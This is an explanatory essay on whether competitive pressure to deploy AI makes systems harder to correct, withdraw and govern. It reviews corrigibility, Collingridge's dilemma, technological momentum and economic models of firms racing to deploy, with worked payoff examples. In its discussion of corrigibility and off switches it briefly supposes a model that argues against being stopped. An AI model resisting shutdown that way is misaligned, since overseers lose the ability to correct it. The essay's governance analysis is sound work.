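# Does Competitive Pressure to Deploy Make AI Systems Harder to Correct and Govern?

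## What it means to keep a deployed AI system correctable and governable

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, and other organisations use them in products, offices and public services. Both can face competitive deployment pressure, which is the loss of money, users, standing or security they expect if they release or adopt an AI system later than a rival. People disagree about whether this pressure makes systems harder to repair, withdraw and regulate once they are in use.

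The worry is that a developer in a hurry tests less, ships sooner and encourages customers to depend on the product, so that by the time a serious fault appears, too many of them rely on it for the developer to shut it down easily. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, adds that a company which shuts a model down may lose customers to a competitor. But customers can also abandon a faulty model more easily when they have a competitor to switch to, and a developer afraid of losing them has a reason to repair faults fast. Early release can also expose faults that laboratory tests would have missed. Keeping a system easy to correct also costs money. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argued that when time is short, as in a rush to be first in a market, a less flexible design can be an equally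 reasonable choice or a better one.

### Correctability, governability and corrigibility

Correctability is how quickly, fully and easily people can find a fault in a deployed AI system and then fix it, limit it, roll the system back to an earlier version or remove it. This requires that someone notices the fault, that someone who knows about it has the authority to act, that a technical means of acting exists, and that using it isn't so expensive or disruptive that people avoid it.

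Faults are hard to notice because tests before release miss some of them. According to *Deployment Corrections*, the range of possible uses is too wide to test, some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers, and users find ways to extend a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to outside tools. Speed also matters. One of the safety requirements for AI deployments in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that overseers can detect and stop a dangerous action in less time than the system needs to carry it out.

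Finding a fault in an AI system doesn't help if the only people who know about it have no power over the system. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for the link between knowledge and power, which requires evidence to reach a body that can demand a response and carry out the correction. That link is missing when nurses see a model's errors every day but their reports go no further than a vendor's help desk.

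A developer has many technical ways to control a model that it hosts and customers reach over the internet. *Deployment Corrections* sorts them into full shutdown and limits on particular users, on how often anyone may call the model, on its capabilities, and on what people may use it for. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, found that four vendors already had partial versions of these controls, including Amazon's and OpenAI's procedures for retiring a model with notice to customers. None of them works on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

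Tran points out that an essential service that leaves its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace its monitoring and identity systems, rebuild its customised models and retrain staff. When these switching costs are high enough to keep a system in use although a better choice exists, its users are locked in. New systems can be withdrawn before this happens. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because the model made things up. *Deployment Corrections* cites both cases and suggests that companies will be less willing to pull models on which many other applications depend. That is plausible, but two early withdrawals cannot establish it, because we don't know what Microsoft would have done if Tay had run for a year inside other companies' software.

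Governability is the ability of people outside the developer, such as regulators, courts and the public, to see what a system does, set rules for it and enforce them. It has the same four requirements as correctability: outsiders must be able to find the fault, hold legal power over the system, have the staff and tools to use that power, and be able to bear the economic and political consequences of using it. A system can be easier to correct than to govern. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) examined COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost rated the means of correction adequate because courts and local governments have restricted or dropped such tools without much technical trouble. Rost rated accountability lower because trade-secret claims keep the method from outside reviewers and no body systematically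 investigates errors. Conversely, Tran observes that a state can hold full legal jurisdiction over a public service but have no workable way to change its AI supplier without interrupting the service.

Neither property is the same as corrigibility, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) defines as the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Some writers, including Tran and Rost, also apply the word to institutions, but in the narrow sense it describes only the model. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to rank emergency calls, and the model stops as soon as an operator tells it to. Meanwhile, the service has let go the staff who used to rank calls by hand, and its contract for the old software has lapsed. The model is perfectly corrigible, but the service still cannot shut it down without leaving people waiting for help within the hour. The US military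 faced a version of this problem when it set out to remove Anthropic's model Claude from its systems.

An off switch therefore solves less than it appears to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the idea of switching a system off: that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. The last assumption does not hold for the ambulance service. Corrigibility is also not strictly necessary for correction, because a model that argues against being stopped is still correctable enough if it runs on one server that a technician can unplug.

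### Four measures

To compare one deployment with another takes something countable. Four measures cover most of what matters.

- Time to detect: how long a fault exists in a released system before someone who could act on it knows of it.
- Time to correct: how long it then takes until a fix, limit, rollback or removal is in force.
- Cost of correcting: what the developer and the users together spend or lose, including work that stops while the system is down.
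- Share of copies or uses reached: how much of the system's actual use the correction changes.

Tay's 16 hours combine the first two measures, as published accounts often do, so readers can't tell which was slow. The measures also trade off against each other. *Deployment Corrections* describes a scenario in which a company learns that people are using its model for a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on prompts but exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. The limit is much less disruptive than shutting the model down, but unlike a shutdown, it lets some misuse continue.

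Collingridge had a similar standard for decisions about technology. As Croy quotes it, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply. This standard covers time and cost but not how widely a correction must be applied, which is often the difficulty with software. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. A remedy has to work across a very large number of firms and settings at once, and oversight by individual humans may not be enough to achieve that.

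### The causal claim and its two links

The claim that competition makes AI systems harder to correct has two parts. The first is that competitive pressure leads organisations to deploy systems faster, with less friction or with more integration. The second is that these changes make correction slower, more expensive or less complete. Friction means the steps, such as reviews, approvals and permissions, that people must complete before using a system or letting it act. Integration is the degree to which other software, workflows, contracts and skills depend on a particular system.

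The route through speed is the most familiar: less time for testing means more faults for users to discover. The route through low friction is subtler. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes people who hand work to AI with little checking, which lets errors through and also wears down their ability to catch errors later. The paper adapts an equation from the economics of technological lock-in:

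$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A, \qquad \frac{\partial P_A}{\partial n_A} < 0$$

Here $U_A$ is what one user gains from relying on AI when $n_A$ users do so, $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort needed to get them, and $r$ is the benefit each additional adopter brings to the others, for example through shared tools. Quality falls as adoption grows, but the user's gain keeps rising as long as $r$ is larger than the quality lost per new adopter divided by $C_A$, so people can keep adopting AI while the work gets worse. The equation describes a possibility and includes no estimate of how fast quality falls in practice.

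*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If one does arise, the system should take no further safety-relevant action until its operators have restored the ability to roll back. To meet this requirement, the ambulance service would have had to keep its old software or some of its old staff.

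Competitive pressure may not change deployment much if a company would have released at the same time anyway, or if its customers pay for reliability and penalize haste. Fast deployment also need not make correction harder. A developer that can release a new version in an afternoon can often release a fix as quickly, and may be able to roll back a version just as easily. Even if pressure speeds up some deployments and fast deployment makes some systems harder to correct, these may be different systems. Pressure might speed up the release of consumer chatbots, which are easy to change, while the systems that prove hard to remove are covered by long government contracts that competition did little to speed up. Evidence for the whole claim therefore has to show both effects in the same deployments.

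Showing that competitive pressure makes AI systems harder to correct also requires a comparison with what would have happened under less pressure. A company that releases a faulty model in a crowded market and struggles to fix it may be careless regardless of competition. Rost had a similar problem when comparing six arrangements for governing AI. Oversight was under more strain where the systems were more capable, but the arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest design, and Rost could not separate the two explanations with six cases. Stronger studies would compare the same company before and after a rival's launch, compare similar adopters with and without close competitors, or vary the pressure in an experiment.

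### Pressure from markets, investors and states

Pressure to deploy can come from market rivals, investors or fear of a rival state, and each can act without the others. Market rivals threaten to take a developer's customers. Economists model the corresponding reward as a first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit that goes to whoever deploys first. Investors want growth that justifies what they have paid, and they can push a company that has no close rival. *Deployment Corrections* expects shareholders as well as customers to resist the withdrawal of a widely used model. A government that fears a rival state is also supposed to be one of the correctors. If it believes that a pause would give an adversary an advantage, the pressure falls on the regulator as well as the developer, and governability may suffer even where the software is easy to change.

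Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report that Collingridge counted competition between firms, nation-states or regional blocs among the obstacles to changing course. He argued that competitors who all work to perfect one line of technology stop exploring alternatives and lose some of their ability to criticise it, and he put less emphasis on haste. On that view, competition does not automatically give dissatisfied users a better option, because rival suppliers may offer much the same product with much the same flaw.

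### Collingridge's dilemma and Hughes's momentum

David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, when they know too little about its effects to say what they should change, but by the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. For example, designers could easily have altered the car in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen that air pollution or leaded petrol would be problems. Later generations could see both problems but had built their lives around driving. Change becomes expensive because technologies grow dependent on one another, so altering one means altering many. Collingridge thought trying to improve prediction was futile and advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Croy objected that this advice requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out,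 because a developer who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much correctability is worth building in.

Some technologies have proved easier to control than the strongest form of the Collingridge dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points to pollution control, civil aviation and, more controversially, civilian nuclear power as risks that industrial democracies have managed well. New machines often do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, and aviation and nuclear power concentrate their risks in standard designs or a few sites under competent operators. The same article finds management harder for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. AI looks more like aviation when a few large companies host the models than when users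 can download them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors sharpens the dilemma for AI, though it adds that Collingridge never called it insurmountable.

Applied to AI, the dilemma implies that the longer a fault stays hidden, the harder it is to correct, because more has been built around it. This alone doesn't show that competition makes correction harder, since a monopolist's product also becomes entrenched. Competitive pressure makes things worse only if it brings forward the date when change becomes hard by more than it brings forward the date when people learn of the fault. Suppose that without a race, users would discover a fault in month 12 and change would become hard in month 18, leaving six months for an easy repair. If a race moved discovery to month 8 and entrenchment to month 6, users would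 discover the fault too late for an easy repair. If it moved discovery to month 8 but entrenchment only to month 15, they would have seven months.

The historian Thomas Hughes also studied the later stage, when change is expensive, but from a different angle. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he used the term technological momentum for the tendency of a large system to keep its growth and direction. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he counted utility managers, engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as parts of the system, along with the machinery. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 10 different frequencies because Parliament had kept electricity supply within the boundaries of old local authorities. British engineers knew this was a bad arrangement and objected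 to it publicly, but it lasted for some time because the obstacle was political.

Momentum can reverse, though Hughes wrote that this takes "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* traces a case in American electric utilities. Early utility managers welcomed state regulation, which protected their monopolies and lowered their borrowing costs, and the system then grew along the same lines into the 1960s. After that, power plants stopped becoming more efficient, the 1973 energy crisis raised prices, and a 1978 federal law encouraged small independent generators. These generators produced power as cheaply as the utilities did, and legislators began to open the industry to competition. In this case competition helped to break the momentum that regulation had built up, so rivalry does not always entrench a system.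 But the rivals arrived when the system was already old, and competition among young suppliers to sign up customers may work differently.

The theory of momentum predicts that faults in AI systems will persist after people discover them. Replacing one model with another may take a day, but the contracts, trained staff, suppliers and investors around it keep the old arrangement in place for years. Momentum is the likely obstacle when people detect a fault quickly but take a long time to correct it. If they find a fault late and repair it at once, the obstacle was ignorance, and earlier testing or wider monitoring would have helped more than reducing dependence on the supplier.

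## Economic models of firms racing to deploy

Economists have mostly studied the first step in the causal claim, whether competitive pressure leads to earlier or riskier release. The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In that model, each developer chooses its level of caution only once. Later models let firms test, wait, and react to a rival, and in some of them competition makes firms more careful.

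### Two firms, two periods

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release decision itself. Two identical firms each have an AI technology that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first period or hold it back until the second. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes an accident, for which the firm pays a liability of $L$. If the technology is unsafe with probability $\lambda$, a lone firm that releases it untested for one period can expect

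$$E_s = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L.$$

Choi and colleagues focus on cases where $E_s$ is negative, so early release loses money on average. If $E_s$ were positive, both firms would release immediately even if they could coordinate, so competition would not change their decisions.

A firm that releases early finds out for certain whether its product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it at the end of the period and suffers no further loss. This assumes that withdrawal is always possible and causes no loss itself. A firm that waits runs a beta test, a trial before public release. A safe product always passes, but an unsafe one fails only with probability $\beta$, so a product that passes is more likely to be safe, though it may still be unsafe.

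The waiting firm can also watch what happens to a rival that has released. The rival's experience is informative because many AI products build on the same few models and tend to share their faults. Choi and colleagues describe this overlap with a correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which makes the probability that both products are safe

$$\mu_{SS} = (1-\lambda)^2 + \rho\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

If each of two products is safe with probability 0.8, both are safe with probability 0.64 when their risks are independent and 0.8 when their risks are perfectly correlated.

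Finally, a firm that releases alone and whose product proves safe keeps a share $k > 1/2$ of the market after its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. Early users supply data that improves the model, a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones, and customers who have built a product into their work face switching costs. Choi and colleagues also note that the data advantage may be weak in some markets.

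The conditions for a race are easiest to see when tests are perfect. Early release then teaches a firm nothing that a test would not, so two firms acting together would both wait. A firm acting alone weighs the early loss, $|E_s|$, against its gain from getting in first:

$$E_p = \delta\,\mu_{SS}\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period ones. The gain depends on both products being safe because a head start is useful only against a rival that will actually enter. Three outcomes are possible:

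- If $E_p$ is greater than $|E_s|$, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Both would earn more if both waited, so this is a race to the bottom.
- If $E_p$ lies between half of $|E_s|$ and the whole of it, a firm releases early only when it expects its rival to. Both waiting and both releasing are stable, and Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.
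- If $E_p$ is less than half of $|E_s|$, both firms wait.

The race driven by fear exists because two firms that release early split the market, and with it the loss from releasing early. Each therefore loses half as much as it would by releasing alone.

### A worked game

Suppose two firms share a technology that is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying it early costs a firm 1 in expectation, and the later market is worth 10 if the technology is safe. If both firms wait, they split the market and each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. If both deploy early, each expects 4 − 1 = 3. If only one deploys early and it takes 80% of the market, it expects 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4 and its rival expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

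| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's payoff if a lone early mover takes 80% | Firm's payoff if a lone early mover takes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy | Wait | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Wait | Deploy | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Deploy | Deploy | 3 | 3 |

If the first firm to deploy wins an 80% share, each firm earns more by deploying, whether its rival waits (5.4 against 4) or deploys (3 against 1.6). Both firms therefore deploy and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had waited. With a 60% share, each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. The threshold is 62.5%, so a modest difference in how loyal customers are to the first product can decide whether the firms race.

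This game charges each early firm the full cost of 1. If two early firms split that cost, as in Choi and colleagues' model, each gets 3.5 when both deploy. At a 60% share, deploying then becomes the better response to a rival that deploys (3.5 against 3.2), while waiting remains the better response to a rival that waits (4 against 3.8). Each firm would therefore hold back without a binding agreement if it were confident that the other would too.

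Shared faults make the race more likely. At a 65% share with the cost split, $E_p$ is 0.96 when the two products' risks are independent, just below the early loss of 1, so a firm races only if it fears the other will. When the risks are identical, $E_p$ rises to 1.2 and both firms deploy whatever the other does. Firms that build on a few common models therefore have more reason to hurry, and a fault they miss is more likely to be in everyone's product.

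### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms deploy more slowly than they would jointly choose to. When tests miss many faults and products share risks, a firm can learn about its own product's risks from a rival's release, so each has a reason to wait for the other to release first.

In an example that fits the equations of Choi and colleagues, two firms have products that are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 0.4 chance that they are safe. A safe product earns 1 per period and an unsafe one loses 1. Tests catch three-quarters of faults, and a firm that launches alone in the first period keeps 60% of the market in the second. That firm loses 0.2 on average in the first period and expects to earn 0.24 in the second, for a total of 0.04. If both firms wait and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.07, so neither goes first. But if one did, the other would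 learn from it at no cost and expect 0.16, which would raise their combined expected earnings from 0.14 to 0.20.

Whether firms release too early or too late depends mainly on how risky the technology is. Choi and colleagues work this out for the case where liability equals profit and both periods count equally. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises from one half, firms first release too early, then too late, and above about 73% they hold back whether they compete or coordinate. A larger first-mover advantage turns late release into early release, but only while the probability that the technology is unsafe is below two-thirds. More precise tests have no consistent effect, since both distortions mostly occur when tests are moderately precise.

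"Too late" here means later than would maximise the two firms' combined profit. If an accident would greatly harm other people, the public may be better off if the firms wait. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, waiting delays the discovery of some faults but also delays customers' dependence on the product.

Choi and colleagues propose correcting firms' incentives by first setting liability at $L = D/(1+C)$, where $D$ is the harm an accident does to society and $C$ is consumers' gain per unit of profit. If $D$ is 30 and $C$ is 2, the right liability is 10. This would be enough to correct a monopolist's incentives, but competing firms would still race, so policy would also have to shrink the first-mover advantage or make the technologies less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models. However, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so this remedy for premature release could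 make faults in released models harder to correct.

### Racing at an expected loss

In the Choi model, a firm deploys only if it expects to profit over the two periods. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a firm may keep racing even when it expects success to leave it worse off. In this model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of that pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

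Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the first firm to deploy gains 20, the other gains nothing, and deployment carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 300. The expected loss from disaster is 30 per firm, so deploying first is worth 20 − 30 = −10, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −30. A firm that is sure its rival will go ahead therefore tries to deploy first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

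A worse disaster does not change this choice. If the loss rises to 3,000, deploying is worth −280 and not deploying is worth −300, so deploying is still better by 20. The shared loss counts equally against both options, so it cancels out. Tan (2025) derives this cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model where the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, a greater danger only widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss. Tan concludes that even a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race.

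The cancellation depends on the rival deploying in any case. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is, the effective hazard $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$:

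| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(a-b)$ | Racing only |
| Between $(1-g)(a-b)$ and $(1-g)a$ | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)a$ | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the table, $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, $a$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $b$ is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing means the firms match the speed of safety research once they are level with it, though this may not be worthwhile if they have run far ahead. With $g = 0.5$, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A greater danger therefore favours restraint. This is the reverse of Tan's result, because here a firm that holds back can prevent the disaster.

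Between the cutoffs, two evenly matched firms would both earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, the race continues because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once.

Restraint also requires firms to know what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, a firm can gain a secret lead before its rival responds. At some levels of risk, firms then keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short. Long private testing may catch more faults in one firm's product, but it can weaken restraint between firms unless they disclose what they have built.

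Tan models a different situation from Fudenberg and Koh. Tan's model fits better when a rival is already committed to deploying or when nobody can see what the rival is doing. Neither model fits an ordinary product release very closely, because a flawed customer-service chatbot, for example, does not destroy its maker's competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow a race by committing credibly to safer development, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry. According to UChicago Harris, this could leave every participant better off. Firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure on each to cut corners. Limits on computing power have less predictable effects, because in markets with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk by giving developers enough for safety as well as speed.

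### How much of the race comes from the prize

A firm may hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because others bear part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives and estimates the size of each. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use to improve AI capabilities during a period of rapid progress. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

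Gan asks how much safer a month of delay must make the industry before a lab will accept it. The required reduction in cumulative risk is

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{impatience}} + \underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{risk borne by others}} + \underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest for the prize}}$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $N$ the number of labs, $\kappa$ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's final value. In Gan's main case the parts come to 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 percentage points, or about 8.3 in total. A rule that set one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab beats another.

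The resulting difference in speed is large. Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% chance. How much of that gap comes from the contest depends on which motive Gan removes first:

| Share of the gap in risk due to the contest | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
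| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the motives reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight against that danger as a lab that counts all of it.

These percentages rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real labs. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two motives leave unexplained. If labs spend heavily on research for some other reason, such as the fees customers will pay for a better model, the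 calculation includes that spending in the contest's share. When racing carries a risk below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed spending. The more robust finding is that impatience and shared danger alone would not make labs race this fast in the main case.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors mean more total risk. In the main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan is less hopeful about what one firm's restraint can achieve. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Slight restraint might even backfire, because rivals respond to it by speeding up when the prize is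 small relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

When labs are required to do more safety work, they use some of the added safety to go faster, which reduces the benefit. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% causes the share devoted to research to rise from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule on pace, the same amount of safety work would reduce the risk to 4%.

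### Customers who pay for safety

The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers, so the model leaves out the main way competition could make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies one language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a penalty.

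The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, and each agency can pay for further training on its own data before it competes for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Because accidents cost money, an agency with fewer accidents can undercut the others and take their sales.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each agency wins sales at the others' expense. In the race models, competing for rivals' business leads firms to accept more risk. In Tsoy's analysis it leads them to reduce risk, because the buyer of an AI model pays for its accidents.

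The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety. It can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies, so it may spend too little. Fierce competition also reduces the agencies' profits and therefore the return on safety spending. As the number of agencies grows, total investment can fall at first, rising only once there are enough agencies to make the supplier's own training worthwhile. A legal minimum would raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

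Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that leading AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. For example, a travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from inventing refund rules, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid, since the victims would mostly be other people.

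Competition should therefore improve safety most where buyers can see a fault and bear its consequences. Tsoy's result also assumes buyers know how accident-prone a model is when they bargain over its price. If they learn this only after building the model into their business, they have less bargaining power.

### From risk taken to later correction

Most of these models cover how early firms deploy or how much risk they accept. None covers how long it takes to repair a fault after release, what the repair costs users or how many copies it reaches. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an unsafe product disappears at the end of the first period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop advancing but cannot go back to an earlier, weaker system, so the danger continues until safety research catches up. In Tsoy's, firms invest in preventing accidents but cannot repair an AI system afterwards.

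The models can show that a race follows from certain assumptions and identify which facts would start or stop one: how much of the market the first firm keeps, how far products share faults, whether rivals can see and respond to restraint, and who pays for accidents. The values used for these quantities are mostly assumed rather than estimated from real markets, and managers may not behave as the models assume.

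The Choi model probably understates the harm from racing because of how it treats switching costs. In the model, switching costs help an early firm keep its customers, which raises $k$ and strengthens the incentive to race, but they do not make withdrawal harder. In practice, customers who cannot easily move to a rival will also struggle if their supplier withdraws the product. Where switching costs are the source of the first-mover advantage, firms will therefore be under the most pressure to deploy early in the markets where an unsafe product is hardest to remove.

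## Economic models of learning from deployment when withdrawal is costly

Releasing an AI system early is less dangerous if the developer can withdraw it. Choi and colleagues assume that it always can. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the same assumption about a single developer that chooses how many people initially get a new algorithm. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who believes that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

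Some AI systems will be hard to withdraw once deployed. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning. The value of an early release then depends on how often withdrawal fails and how much the developer could learn by waiting.

### A worked example

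Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 per period if it is safe and causes a harm of 60 per period if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.1. There are two periods, and one period of use reveals any fault. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 in the first period. If withdrawal always works, the second period adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 12. Waiting one period for a perfect test is worth 9, because the benefit of a safe system starts a period later.

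If withdrawal fails 60% of the time, the value of deploying now falls by a further 0.1 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.6, to 8.4, and waiting becomes the better choice. The two options are equally valuable when withdrawal fails half the time.

Waiting is this valuable only if the test is informative. If the developer waits and learns nothing, it releases the same risky system one period later, which is worth 3. Deploying now is worth more, even if withdrawal never works.

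| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal always works | 12 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal fails 60% of the time | 8.4 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal always fails | 6 |
| Wait for a test that catches every fault | 9 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of all faults | 6 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 3 |

If $f$ is the chance that withdrawal fails and $c$ is the chance that the test catches a fault, deploying now is worth $12 - 6f$ and waiting is worth $3 + 6c$, so deploying now is better whenever $f + c$ is less than 1.5. The case for early release is strongest when withdrawal works or tests are poor, and weak when a good test exists and the system would be hard to remove.

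The 50% break-even rate assumes that a system nobody can withdraw does harm for only one more period. If the harm lasted ten more periods, the break-even rate would fall to 5%. A small risk of long entrenchment can therefore outweigh the benefit of starting early.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. When a disaster strikes, a sector that has adopted the technology cannot switch back with probability $\eta$. A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch only if

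$$\underbrace{\alpha Q_N - Q_O}_{\text{gain now}} \;>\; \underbrace{\mu\lambda}_{\text{disaster risk}} \times \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{chance of being stuck}} \times \underbrace{\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]}_{\text{cost of being stuck}}$$

Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. The planner's probability that a disaster is coming is $\mu$, and if one is coming, it arrives at rate $\lambda$ and does damage $\delta Q_N$. The discount rate is $\rho$. The only reason to delay adoption in this model is that a sector might be unable to switch back. If every sector could always switch back, $\eta$ would be zero, the right-hand side would vanish, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive.

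Delay helps because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years to arrive on average. That chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first and speeds up adoption as a disaster comes to seem less likely. The example assumes that the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, that half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years.

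For a technology that grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its misuse also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

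These timelines depend heavily on the chosen numbers. For instance, both technologies start at equal quality, so a sector loses very little by waiting in the early years. An AI system that was already much better than what it replaced would justify faster adoption.

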